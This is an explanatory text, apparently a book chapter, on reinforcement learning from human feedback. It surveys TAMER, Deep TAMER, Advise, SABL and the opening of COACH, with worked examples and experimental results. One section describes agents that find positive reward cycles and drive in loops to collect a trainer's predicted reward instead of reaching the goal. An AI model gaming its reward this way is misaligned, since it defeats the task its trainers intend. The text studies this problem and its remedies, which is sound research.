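The programs behind Cobot, the prosthetic arm and Sophie all treated feedback as reward and tried to collect as much of it as possible over time. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed predicting the feedback instead. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a program learns what rating the trainer would give each action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

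TAMER treats a trainer's rating as an action value rather than a reward, which makes sense if trainers think ahead when they judge. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces but leads to trouble later. A trainer who foresees the trouble will punish the move straight away. Predicting her ratings is then a supervised learning problem, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples.

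### From a key press to a choice

The basic algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The trainer watches an action and presses a key for "good", a key for "bad", or nothing.
2. If she pressed a key, the program compares her rating with the one it had predicted, and shifts its model towards hers.
3. The program predicts a rating for every action now available and takes the one with the highest prediction.

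Knox and Stone first tried this on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and completes rows to clear them. Their program chose where each piece landed. It described the board by 22 numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them), and it described an action by how much it changed these numbers. To predict a rating, the model multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results. After a press, it corrects each weight:

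$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(h - \hat{H})\,\Delta f_i$$

Here h is the trainer's rating, Ĥ the predicted rating, Δf the change in one of the numbers, w its weight, and α the size of the correction.

Suppose the model used only the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, with both weights at 0 and α at 0.1. The program drops a piece that creates one hole and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer presses "bad" (−1). The model had predicted 0, so both weights fall to −0.1. The next piece can either add a row of height without making a hole, with a predicted rating of −0.1, or make two holes without adding height, with a predicted −0.2. The program chooses to add height, and the trainer presses "good" (+1). The error is 1.1, which raises the weight for height to 0.01 and leaves the weight for holes at −0.1. After two presses, the model predicts low ratings for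 making holes on any board, including new ones. Sophie's algorithm could not generalise like this, because it kept a separate estimate for every action in every state.

TAMER amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0. The term for the next state drops out of the Q-learning update that Sophie used, so the estimate for an action follows the ratings for that action. This also limits the damage from a misplaced reward, which can't spread to earlier actions the way it did in the example with Sophie's flour. A model that generalises can still spread it to similar actions.

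TAMER does not update its model when the trainer presses nothing, because she may be distracted or may have stopped training. So if she walks away, the agent keeps doing what it has learned, unlike the prosthetic arm's controller.

The program usually doesn't need random exploration either. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted rating eventually drops below another action's, and the program tries that one instead. This works only if the trainer knows which actions are good. The program may never try the best action if she has never thought of it.

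Knox and colleagues also expected ratings to change during training. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall will first reward it for approaching the wall, and later only for touching the circle. TAMER therefore uses updates that let new ratings override old ones. The expectation that ratings would change was a conjecture, supported mainly by the decline in feedback in the Cobot study, which boredom might also explain. But changing ratings caused problems for TAMER in a later robot experiment by MacGlashan's group.

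### Which action a late press refers to

In Tetris, the trainer had more than a second to judge each piece. Many tasks are much faster, and in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone extended TAMER to handle them. They divided each rating among the recent actions it might refer to, giving each action a share equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. They calculated these probabilities from an assumption about how long people take to react.

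Suppose the agent acts every 0.15 seconds, and trainers take between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, the credit works out as follows:

| When the action took place | Time inside the window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
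| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The algorithm then averages the features of these actions in the same proportions, predicts a rating for this average, and uses the error to correct the model. If the trainer meant only one of the actions, the others get undeserved credit. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm because, over many presses, the action she cares about should appear in the window repeatedly while the actions around it vary.

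The right window depends on the task. Knox and colleagues suggested a curve that rises quickly after a minimum delay and then tails off, like the reaction times in a 1984 psychology study of people searching for items on a screen. In practice, they mostly used flat windows, from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in the first fast task and 0.2 to 0.8 seconds on a robot. Either window is a large improvement on the prosthetic arm's algorithm, which gave nearly all the credit to a single 5-millisecond step.

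Knox and colleagues recognised that none of these windows can handle anticipatory rewards like those from Sophie's trainers. In their example, a dog owner shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake. She doesn't mind the staring, but a backward-looking window would teach the dog not to stare.

### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no technical background, trained Tetris agents. Nobody told them how the program learned. Each person practised on two agents before training a third, and Knox and Stone report the results for the third. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines.

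Knox and Stone set this against published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Learner | Best average (lines per game) | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned Tetris far faster than the other programs. The three strongest had made no progress after 100 games, but the best of them eventually cleared almost nine thousand times as many lines as TAMER. TAMER's average is a rough estimate because it comes from one game per trainer, and Tetris scores depend heavily on luck.

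Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning method limited the agent. Some of the much stronger programs used the same description of the board and the same kind of weighted sum, so the description was good enough for excellent play. But TAMER corrected its weights by a fixed fraction after each rating, and similar updates had repeatedly failed in Tetris. The weighted sum may also be better at representing a good policy than at predicting ratings. The results show that human ratings can quickly produce a decent player, but not that they can produce an excellent one.

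The faster task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill. The car can't drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, and Knox and Stone counted only the second and third agents.

They compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that received −1 for every step before the goal. They tuned the settings of one Sarsa(λ) version for good results over 3 attempts and those of another for good results over 20. The TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the 3-attempt version throughout. The TAMER agents also beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two did about equally well. Agents trained by the five best trainers beat both versions, while those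 trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

This is a fairer test than Tetris because Knox and Stone ran both methods themselves and tuned the competing method carefully. The advantage is smaller, but it appears from the start, when mistakes on a real machine would do the most damage.

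### Adding the task's own reward

Since people help most at the beginning and reinforcement learning often does better in the end, it's natural to combine the two. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone tested eight ways to do so in mountain car. They took finished rating models from two of the 19 trainers, one of them typical and the other the best, and used the predicted ratings to help Sarsa(λ) over 500 attempts. The results below are for the starting values that suited most methods best:

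| How the learner used the predicted ratings | Total reward compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| Added them to the action values when choosing an action, but not when learning | best of all, with both models |
| Let the TAMER agent choose some of the actions | second best |
| Added them to the task's reward | better |
| Added them permanently to the action values | better |
| Used them as starting action values | not consistently better |
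| Rewarded moves to states with higher predicted ratings | little effect |
| Offered TAMER's choice as an extra action | better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Fed them to the learner as an extra input | consistently worse |

In the three most successful methods, the ratings lost influence over time, so the trainer's knowledge guided the early attempts and the task's own reward determined the final policy. Either the ratings' weight or the probability of letting TAMER choose the action shrank by 2% after every attempt, to about 13% of its starting value after 100 attempts. With the typical model, several combinations did better than either TAMER or Sarsa(λ) alone, and most stayed ahead even when Sarsa(λ) had twice as many attempts.

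The choice of starting action values mattered because the task's reward is always negative. If every value starts at 0, any action looks worse once the learner has tried it, so pushing the learner towards the actions the trainer liked made those actions look worst. When the values started at about −120, which is worse than a good policy achieves, trying a good action made it look better, and the trainer's advice took effect.

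The method that rewarded moves to highly rated states failed. It used the ratings to compare states, while the more successful methods used them to compare actions. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback mainly shows which action is better in a given situation and gives little information about which situations are better. A true action value would include both. The ratings may therefore be closer to an advantage or a label than TAMER's original reasoning implies. However, these trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which ignores comparisons between states. The evidence comes from one task and two trainers, and Knox and Stone report only the best of several settings for each method.

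### Five behaviours for one robot

In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot at MIT (*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*). Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. Its program's only inputs were the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room. The trainer pressed buttons on a presentation remote to give a rating of +1 or −1.

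The program predicted a rating for each action by averaging the ratings that the same action had received in similar positions. It pulled these predictions towards zero when the positions were less similar, so that a few early punishments would not put Nexi off an action everywhere. By changing only the feedback and the way he moved the object, the trainer taught Nexi five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Minutes of active training |
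|---|---|---|
| Go to | drive up to the object and stop | 27.3 |
| Conversational distance | stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | turn its back on the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | move away when the object is behind it | 7.3 |

These times cover only successful sessions, and the trainer was Knox himself. Because he is an expert with TAMER, they don't show how well an ordinary owner would do.

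Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the program's record did not match what the trainer saw. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it chose an action, so a press could be credited to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see it. More often, the object left the range of the cameras that tracked it. The program kept using the object's last known position, while the trainer, who could still see the object, rated Nexi's behaviour by the object's actual position. No assumption about reaction times would have fixed this, because the press was matched to the right moment but the program had the wrong position for the object. An alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object solved the tracking problem, and training then succeeded for the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions.

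### Loops that never reach the goal

Looking ahead to future rewards can lead to positive reward cycles, like the garden robot's loop. This is a reason to use a discount factor of 0, though it may seem crude because the point of most reinforcement learning is to take future rewards into account.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal, and the trainer gives +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back. The run ends at the goal. The robot can walk straight there, or it can step forward and back forever:

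| γ | Five steps to the goal | Forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 2.89 |
| 0.94 | 4.43 | 4.55 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 5 | no limit |

The loop collects more reward than the direct route once γ exceeds roughly 0.94. Above about 0.82, the robot already does better by walking four steps and then stepping back and forth just in front of the goal than by finishing. A bigger reward at the goal would help, but at γ = 0.99 the last step would have to give about 25 instead of 1, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. At γ = 0, the robot only compares +1 for going forward with −0.5 for going back, so it goes forward five times and reaches the goal.

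Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), found that earlier researchers had all discounted human reward unusually heavily. Most had used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and the 0.99 used for the prosthetic arm was also low given its short time steps. Nobody seemed to have noticed the pattern, and Knox and Stone had to email some of the researchers to learn which values they had used.

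They suspected positive reward cycles were the reason. In their own Tetris and mountain car studies, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. To test this, they took the rating models from the 19 mountain car trainers and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the predicted ratings at different discount factors. Each run lasted 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal.

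The car ended up with the worst possible result under all 19 models at γ = 1 and under 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The agents often drove well at first, then got worse as they found ways to get more predicted reward. Knox and Stone watched agents trained at γ = 1 with five of the models, and all five were driving in loops. Predicted reward also rose as performance fell, as one would expect if the algorithm was finding loops. If it had failed to learn, both predicted reward and performance should have been low.

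However, the trainers had given these ratings to TAMER agents, and they might have rated differently if the agent had looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in a small grid, where people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. This experiment also supported heavy discounting.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) studied the trainers more directly by asking people to teach a cartoon dog to reach a house by staying on a path and out of a garden, a task much like the garden robot's. People could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats, on a scale the researchers coded from −1 to 1.

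In one experiment, 39 people rated every possible move separately. The ratings from 36 of them contained a positive reward cycle, meaning the dog could follow the path almost to the door, walk back through the garden and collect more reward than punishment. The net reward averaged 1.20 per lap. In another experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight game days. On the last day the dog walked this loop, and 24 people gave it more reward than punishment. By then, people were giving smaller rewards for correct steps than they had earlier, which may explain why a smaller share of them rewarded the loop than in the first experiment.

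These people knew that dogs like treats. In the first experiment, 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises afterwards. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to comment on an action, and expect the learner to take them that way. A follow-up by Ho, Cushman and colleagues has this conclusion as its title: *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. However, the dog's moves were scripted, and the loop appeared only once. Someone who watched a dog repeat the loop for treats would probably stop giving them.

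The experiment also exposes a weakness in TAMER. Seventeen of the 39 people mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner with γ at 0 then has little basis for choosing a direction, because a step towards the door and a step away from it earn similar ratings. Ignoring future rewards prevents the learner from collecting praise in a loop, but the learner can reach the goal only if the trainer rates the right step higher than the wrong one.

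### The price of ignoring the future

With γ at 0, TAMER ignores later rewards, so the trainer must know the long-term consequences of each action and judge it accordingly. In mountain car, for example, she has to reward the car for driving away from the goal when it needs a run-up. If she punishes this because it looks like the wrong direction, the car will never build up enough speed, and a later reward for reaching the goal can't correct her mistake.

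The trainer also has to show what is right in every kind of situation, such as turning left at a particular corner. With a higher discount factor, she could reward the robot for reaching the door and let the algorithm work out how to get there, perhaps by a route she hadn't thought of. The robot could also cope better with changes. If someone leaves a wheelbarrow on the garden path, a robot that has learned the value of reaching the door can look for another route, whereas a TAMER robot has learned only that its trainer likes it to follow the path.

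Knox and Stone tried to recover these advantages in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) and *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015). They turned tasks that end into continuing ones, so that reaching the goal no longer stopped the rewards. If the robot in the five-step example goes straight back to the start each time it reaches the goal, it can earn +1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 100, compared with about 25 for the loop, so finishing becomes the better choice.

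With this change, an algorithm called VI-TAMER learned successfully from human reward while taking future reward into account. Knox and Stone describe it as the first to do so, and found that it gave the agent a better understanding of the task's goal. But VI-TAMER updated its estimates for every state on each pass, which is practical in a small grid but not in a large environment. When the algorithm updated states near the agent more often than distant ones, the trainers' positive bias caused problems again, even in continuing tasks.

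### Deep TAMER

The early TAMER agents learned from a few numbers that researchers had chosen, such as column heights or the distance to an object. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple rating model with a deep neural network that could learn from images. They tested it on Bowling, an Atari game in which the player positions a bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

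The program received the two latest screens, a total of 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of ratings would not be enough to train a network to interpret such images, so the researchers trained part of it in advance using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other is trained to reconstruct it. This stage used screens from a game played at random and needed no human ratings. The trained compressor reduced each pair of screens to 100 numbers, so the trainer's feedback only had to train a small network that predicted ratings from those numbers.

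Deep TAMER also used each rating many times. It updated the network as soon as a rating came in, then stored the rating for later updates. Trainers gave about one rating every 25 steps, while the program learned from stored ratings every 10 steps.

The window for delayed feedback ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds before a press. At 20 steps a second, each rating applied to about 76 steps. The wide window suits a game in which the ball takes time to reach the pins, but it also assigns the rating to many steps that had no effect on the result.

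Nine people each played two games, practised training an agent for 10 minutes and then trained a new one for 15. On average, the agents beat their trainers' scores after 7 minutes of training. By the end, they had also beaten the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine trained an agent that played better than they did.

The alternatives did much worse. Double DQN and A3C, two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, learned nothing useful in 15 minutes and still did not play well after 50 to 100 million steps. Several such methods scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training. Five other people tried the original TAMER on the same images, and it failed too, probably because a weighted sum of pixels predicts ratings poorly.

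The comparison with the original TAMER shows that the changes to the network, the advance training and the reuse of ratings work better together, but not which of them matter, because all three were made at once. The choice of game also favours TAMER. Reinforcement learning does poorly at Bowling, probably because points arrive long after the actions that earned them, whereas a person can see within seconds whether a throw is going well. A game is also ten rounds of much the same short task, so the trainer never has to judge a move by its effects several minutes later.

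## Advise and SABL: unreliable trainers and silence

TAMER uses the same rule to correct its predictions however reliable the trainer is, and it learns nothing from her silence. Two later methods, Advise and SABL, model the trainer. Advise accounts for her mistakes, and SABL also infers what she means when she doesn't respond. Both treat a press of "good" as a label, meaning evidence that the action was right.

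### Counting labels

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise. The group included Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Thomaz, who had run the Sophie's Kitchen experiments. They describe a trainer by two numbers:

- Consistency (C) is the probability that a label is correct.
- Likelihood (L) is the probability that the trainer labels an action at all.

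With C at 0.8 and L at 0.5, the trainer on average labels half of the actions and gets one label in five wrong. Griffith and colleagues assume that she always knows the right answer, and that errors arise between what she means and what the program receives, for example when her finger slips.

Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action really is the best one, the probability of getting those labels is C^r × (1−C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is (1−C)^r × C^w. Advise starts by giving the action an even chance of being best, so Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two. Each "wrong" cancels one "right", and only the difference Δ = r − w remains:

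$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones and C at 0.8, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. With C at 0.55, the same labels give 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025) = 0.60, and the trainer would need to give 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 0.94. At C = 0.5, her labels have no effect. Below 0.5, "right" counts as evidence against an action, so a trainer who is nearly always wrong is as useful as one who is nearly always right, provided the program uses the correct C for her.

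A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. Δ is a number, but it only determines how confident the program is that an action is right. A fifth "right" raises that confidence without making the action worth more, so the program gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised actions.

In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has only one best action. Labels for one action then affect the others:

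$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_{s,j}}$$

Here π_F is the policy that the feedback supports, and the sum covers the other actions in the same state. In the garden, one "wrong" for driving into the flowers raises the chance that going up is the best action from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Adding the agent's own experience

An Advise agent also learns from the task's reward. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent draws values from these ranges many times and counts how often each action comes out highest to estimate the probability that it is best. It multiplies this by the probability from the feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1.

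Suppose the garden robot's early experience gives driving over the flowers a 70% chance of being best and going up a 30% chance. The trainer has labelled going up "right" twice. At C = 0.8, the combined probability that going up is best is (0.3 × 0.94) / (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06), or about 0.87, so her labels outweigh the robot's experience. At C = 0.55 it is 0.39, so the robot still favours driving over the flowers.

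The balance shifts automatically as either source of evidence grows. In the methods Knox and Stone had tested, by contrast, the designer had to choose how strongly the ratings counted and how quickly their influence faded.

### Four simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated feedback. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program then gave labels with a consistency and likelihood that they set. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers subtracted 10 from the reward of all but one to preserve the assumption of a single best action.

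The tests used two small games. In Pac-Man, on a 5×5 grid, the player had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4×4 grid, a frog had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. The rival methods were action biasing and control sharing, which had done best in Knox and Stone's mountain car tests, and reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the task's reward. The table shows the reward collected over 300 games, averaged over 500 runs. A score of 0 means feedback brought no benefit over learning alone, and 1 is the maximum.

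| Simulated trainer | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, right 55% of the time | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always right | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
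| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Labels 50% of actions, right 80% of the time | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The original table swaps the settings of the two middle trainers in its headings. The rows here follow the paper's text and graphs.)

Advise did best in six of the eight tests. Its main strength was that bad feedback barely harmed it. When labels were right only 55% of the time, Advise gave them almost no weight, while all three other methods did much worse in Pac-Man than an agent with no trainer. Reward shaping also had the old problem of loops. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep its rewards at 1 because larger ones could trap the frog in a loop.

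The comparison favours Advise because the researchers gave it the true value of C, whereas they tuned the rival methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings for the other trainers. They found that the best setting for action biasing depended on the trainer. In Pac-Man, counting each label as a reward of 1,000 helped when labels were right 80% of the time but badly slowed learning when they were right 55% of the time.

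They also gave Advise the wrong value of C. The simulated trainer was right 80% of the time and labelled half of the actions. When Advise assumed 55%, it gained almost nothing from the feedback. When it assumed 100%, it learned faster than with the correct value. Assuming 100% is risky in general, because an action is then ruled out completely if it has even one more "wrong" label than "right" labels, and with infrequent feedback the labels needed to correct a mistake may never come.

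Griffith and colleagues tested a larger version of Frogger, with over 33,000 states, without changing any settings. Advise still sped up learning, but the rival methods had almost no effect because the feedback's influence on them faded too early. This is probably the best argument for Advise, since C describes the trainer and so doesn't need retuning for every new task.

### Real people give the labels

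Two years later, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move, so timing was not a problem. A learning agent then played 1,000 games using each person's labels, assuming C = 0.7.

The researchers also tested whether instructions change what silence means. After the volunteers had labelled two recordings, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and told the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Both groups then labelled mirror images of the same recordings.

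| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

Real people did better than the simulated teacher, which the researchers had not expected. The simulated teacher knew one way of winning and marked any departure from it as bad, while people approved of several good strategies. The agent here used the simpler formula, which allows more than one good action in a state.

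Labels became less useful when people believed that silence meant approval. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since the other group's labels stayed about as good as before. But the group whose labels got worse was also told to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better. This much stricter standard, close to the simulated teacher's, may explain the drop on its own.

People stayed silent about 30% of the time. Counting these silences as approval improved the results, even for people who had heard that silence meant criticism. This may have more to do with the recorded games than with how people used silence, because the researchers had played those games themselves and played reasonably well. Marking every action "good" also worked better than marking every action "bad".

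A faster task gave a much less encouraging result. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had ten people judge a mountain car's last action with yes or no, and ten others suggest its next action. Both groups had about half a second per step. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the judgements. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the judgements can't have been right much more than half the time, and at that level Advise would learn almost nothing from them.

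Bignold and colleagues suspect that the judgements came too late. The best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late "left" is still good advice, but an untrained car keeps changing its action, so a late "yes" is often applied to the wrong one. Advise doesn't correct for this delay. It applies every label to the action just taken, and the Advise paper leaves delayed feedback to future work.

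### What silence means

Advise's formula does not use L. An action without a label leaves Δ unchanged, whatever the trainer's reason for not responding. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that ignoring silence wastes information. A dog whose trainer gives treats for correct behaviour and ignores mistakes can infer from a missing treat that it did something wrong, while a dog whose owner only ever scolds can infer from silence that it did nothing wrong.

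Their method, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), assumes that the trainer first judges the action, with a probability ε of getting it wrong, and then decides whether to respond. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was right and μ⁻ if she thinks it was wrong. The chance of silence is therefore:

- after a right action: (1−ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1−ε)μ⁻

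The table shows what one silence does to an action that had a 50% chance of being right, if the trainer misjudges 5% of actions:

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | New chance that the action is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |

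An explicit reward would raise the chance to 95% in all three cases, so silence from a trainer with a strong habit is nearly as informative as a key press.

SABL needs to know the trainer's habit in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers it. Suppose the trainer has already made clear, through rewards, which way a dog should run when a rat comes from the left. I-SABL can check how often she stayed silent when the dog got this right and when it got it wrong, and use the answer to interpret her silence about rats from other directions. It alternates between estimating her habit and choosing the action a with the highest score in each situation, until its choices stop changing:

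$$\alpha\,(n_a^{+} - n_a^{-}) + \beta\,n_a^{0}$$

The three counts are the numbers of rewards, punishments and silences that followed the action. The term in brackets is the same Δ that Advise uses. The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if silence tends to follow right actions, negative if it tends to follow wrong ones, and zero if silence is uninformative.

### Dogs, rats and dog trainers

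A longer account, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), reports how people used the method. Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats, which appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points around the screen. The dog could run in four directions, and its trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

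| Trainer's habit | Volunteers (sessions) | Paid online workers (sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly rewards | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly punishes | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 10 |

The researchers had recruited many of the volunteers through dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring mistakes is common advice. That probably explains much of the difference. The paid workers also earned a bonus if the dog learned well, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow had no clear effect.

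In the first volunteer study, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog. The version of SABL tested assumed that trainers were equally likely to respond to right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence. The two comparison methods treated feedback as numbers and averaged it. The TAMER-like method also ignored silence, while the Cobot-like method counted it as a reward of 0. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the TAMER-like method and 19% with the Cobot-like one.

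SABL and the TAMER-like method both ignored silence, so silence can't explain why SABL did better. Treating feedback as evidence may have helped, but SABL also used only the last key press after each action, which let a trainer correct a slip, while the other methods added all the presses together. The study can't show how much each difference contributed.

The second study is a better test of whether silence is useful, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. Of 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two algorithms were about equally quick to get half or three quarters of the task right, which is expected if I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. Both studies counted only sessions that the participant declared finished, so their results exclude people who gave up.

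Simulated trainers made it possible to test what happens when the program assumes the wrong habit. They taught an agent to navigate a 15×15 grid, and the table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the intended behaviour:

| Trainer's actual habit | I-SABL | SABL, assuming she responds to everything | SABL, assuming she mostly rewards | SABL, assuming she mostly punishes |
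|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring a trainer's silence slowed learning, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning altogether. I-SABL avoided both problems with little downside. However, the simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes, and real trainers don't.

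### Repeated errors and changing habits

Advise and SABL both assume that each error is independent of the others. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose a trainer believes that a mountain car should never drive away from its goal. If she marks a necessary run-up "wrong" five times, Advise with C at 0.8 gives the run-up a 0.1% chance of being right. The estimate is so low because five independent errors would be very rare, but hers all come from the same mistaken belief.

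The error rate also varies with the person and the task. Loftin and colleagues, whose task allowed two seconds per action, estimated it at 8.5% among their volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid workers. Both figures are far below what the mountain car judgements imply. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) therefore estimates each trainer's consistency during learning. This worked almost as well as knowing the true consistency, even with trainers who deliberately gave wrong feedback.

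Both methods also assume that the trainer wants the same behaviour from start to finish. If a trainer has rewarded her dog 20 times for approaching a wall and now wants it to touch the circle there, she needs 20 "wrong" labels just to bring Δ back to zero. TAMER adapts faster because new ratings override old ones.

SABL has a further problem if the trainer leaves, because it still treats silence as feedback. Suppose she mostly gives rewards, and the program assigns 99% probability to an action being correct when she leaves. After three repetitions without a response, that probability falls to about 30%. If she mostly gives punishments, the program treats her silence as approval of whatever it does. I-SABL could revise its estimate of her habit, but only slowly, because it fits one habit to the whole session. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) simulates the trainer's departure and reports that it impaired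 earlier algorithms. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Kessler Faulkner and others that allows for inattentive trainers.

Trainers who stay may also change their habits. In the first volunteer study, people kept to one habit in about 85% of sessions. One exception was a participant who ignored mistakes throughout and rewarded every correct move at first, but only occasional ones as the dog improved. Silence therefore indicated a mistake at first but later meant very little. This trainer's feedback depended on how well the dog was already doing. MacGlashan and colleagues, who included six of SABL's seven developers, later based a new algorithm on this pattern.

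## COACH: feedback that depends on how well the learner already does

A trainer may praise a dog less as it improves because she is bored, tired or satisfied, and we can't tell which from the amount of feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked at whether people praised or punished. If people judge an action against what the learner usually does, they should praise a mediocre move from a bad learner and punish the same move from a good one. Boredom would only weaken the feedback, without turning praise into punishment.

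### The same step from three dogs

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. Participants first learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and watched examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

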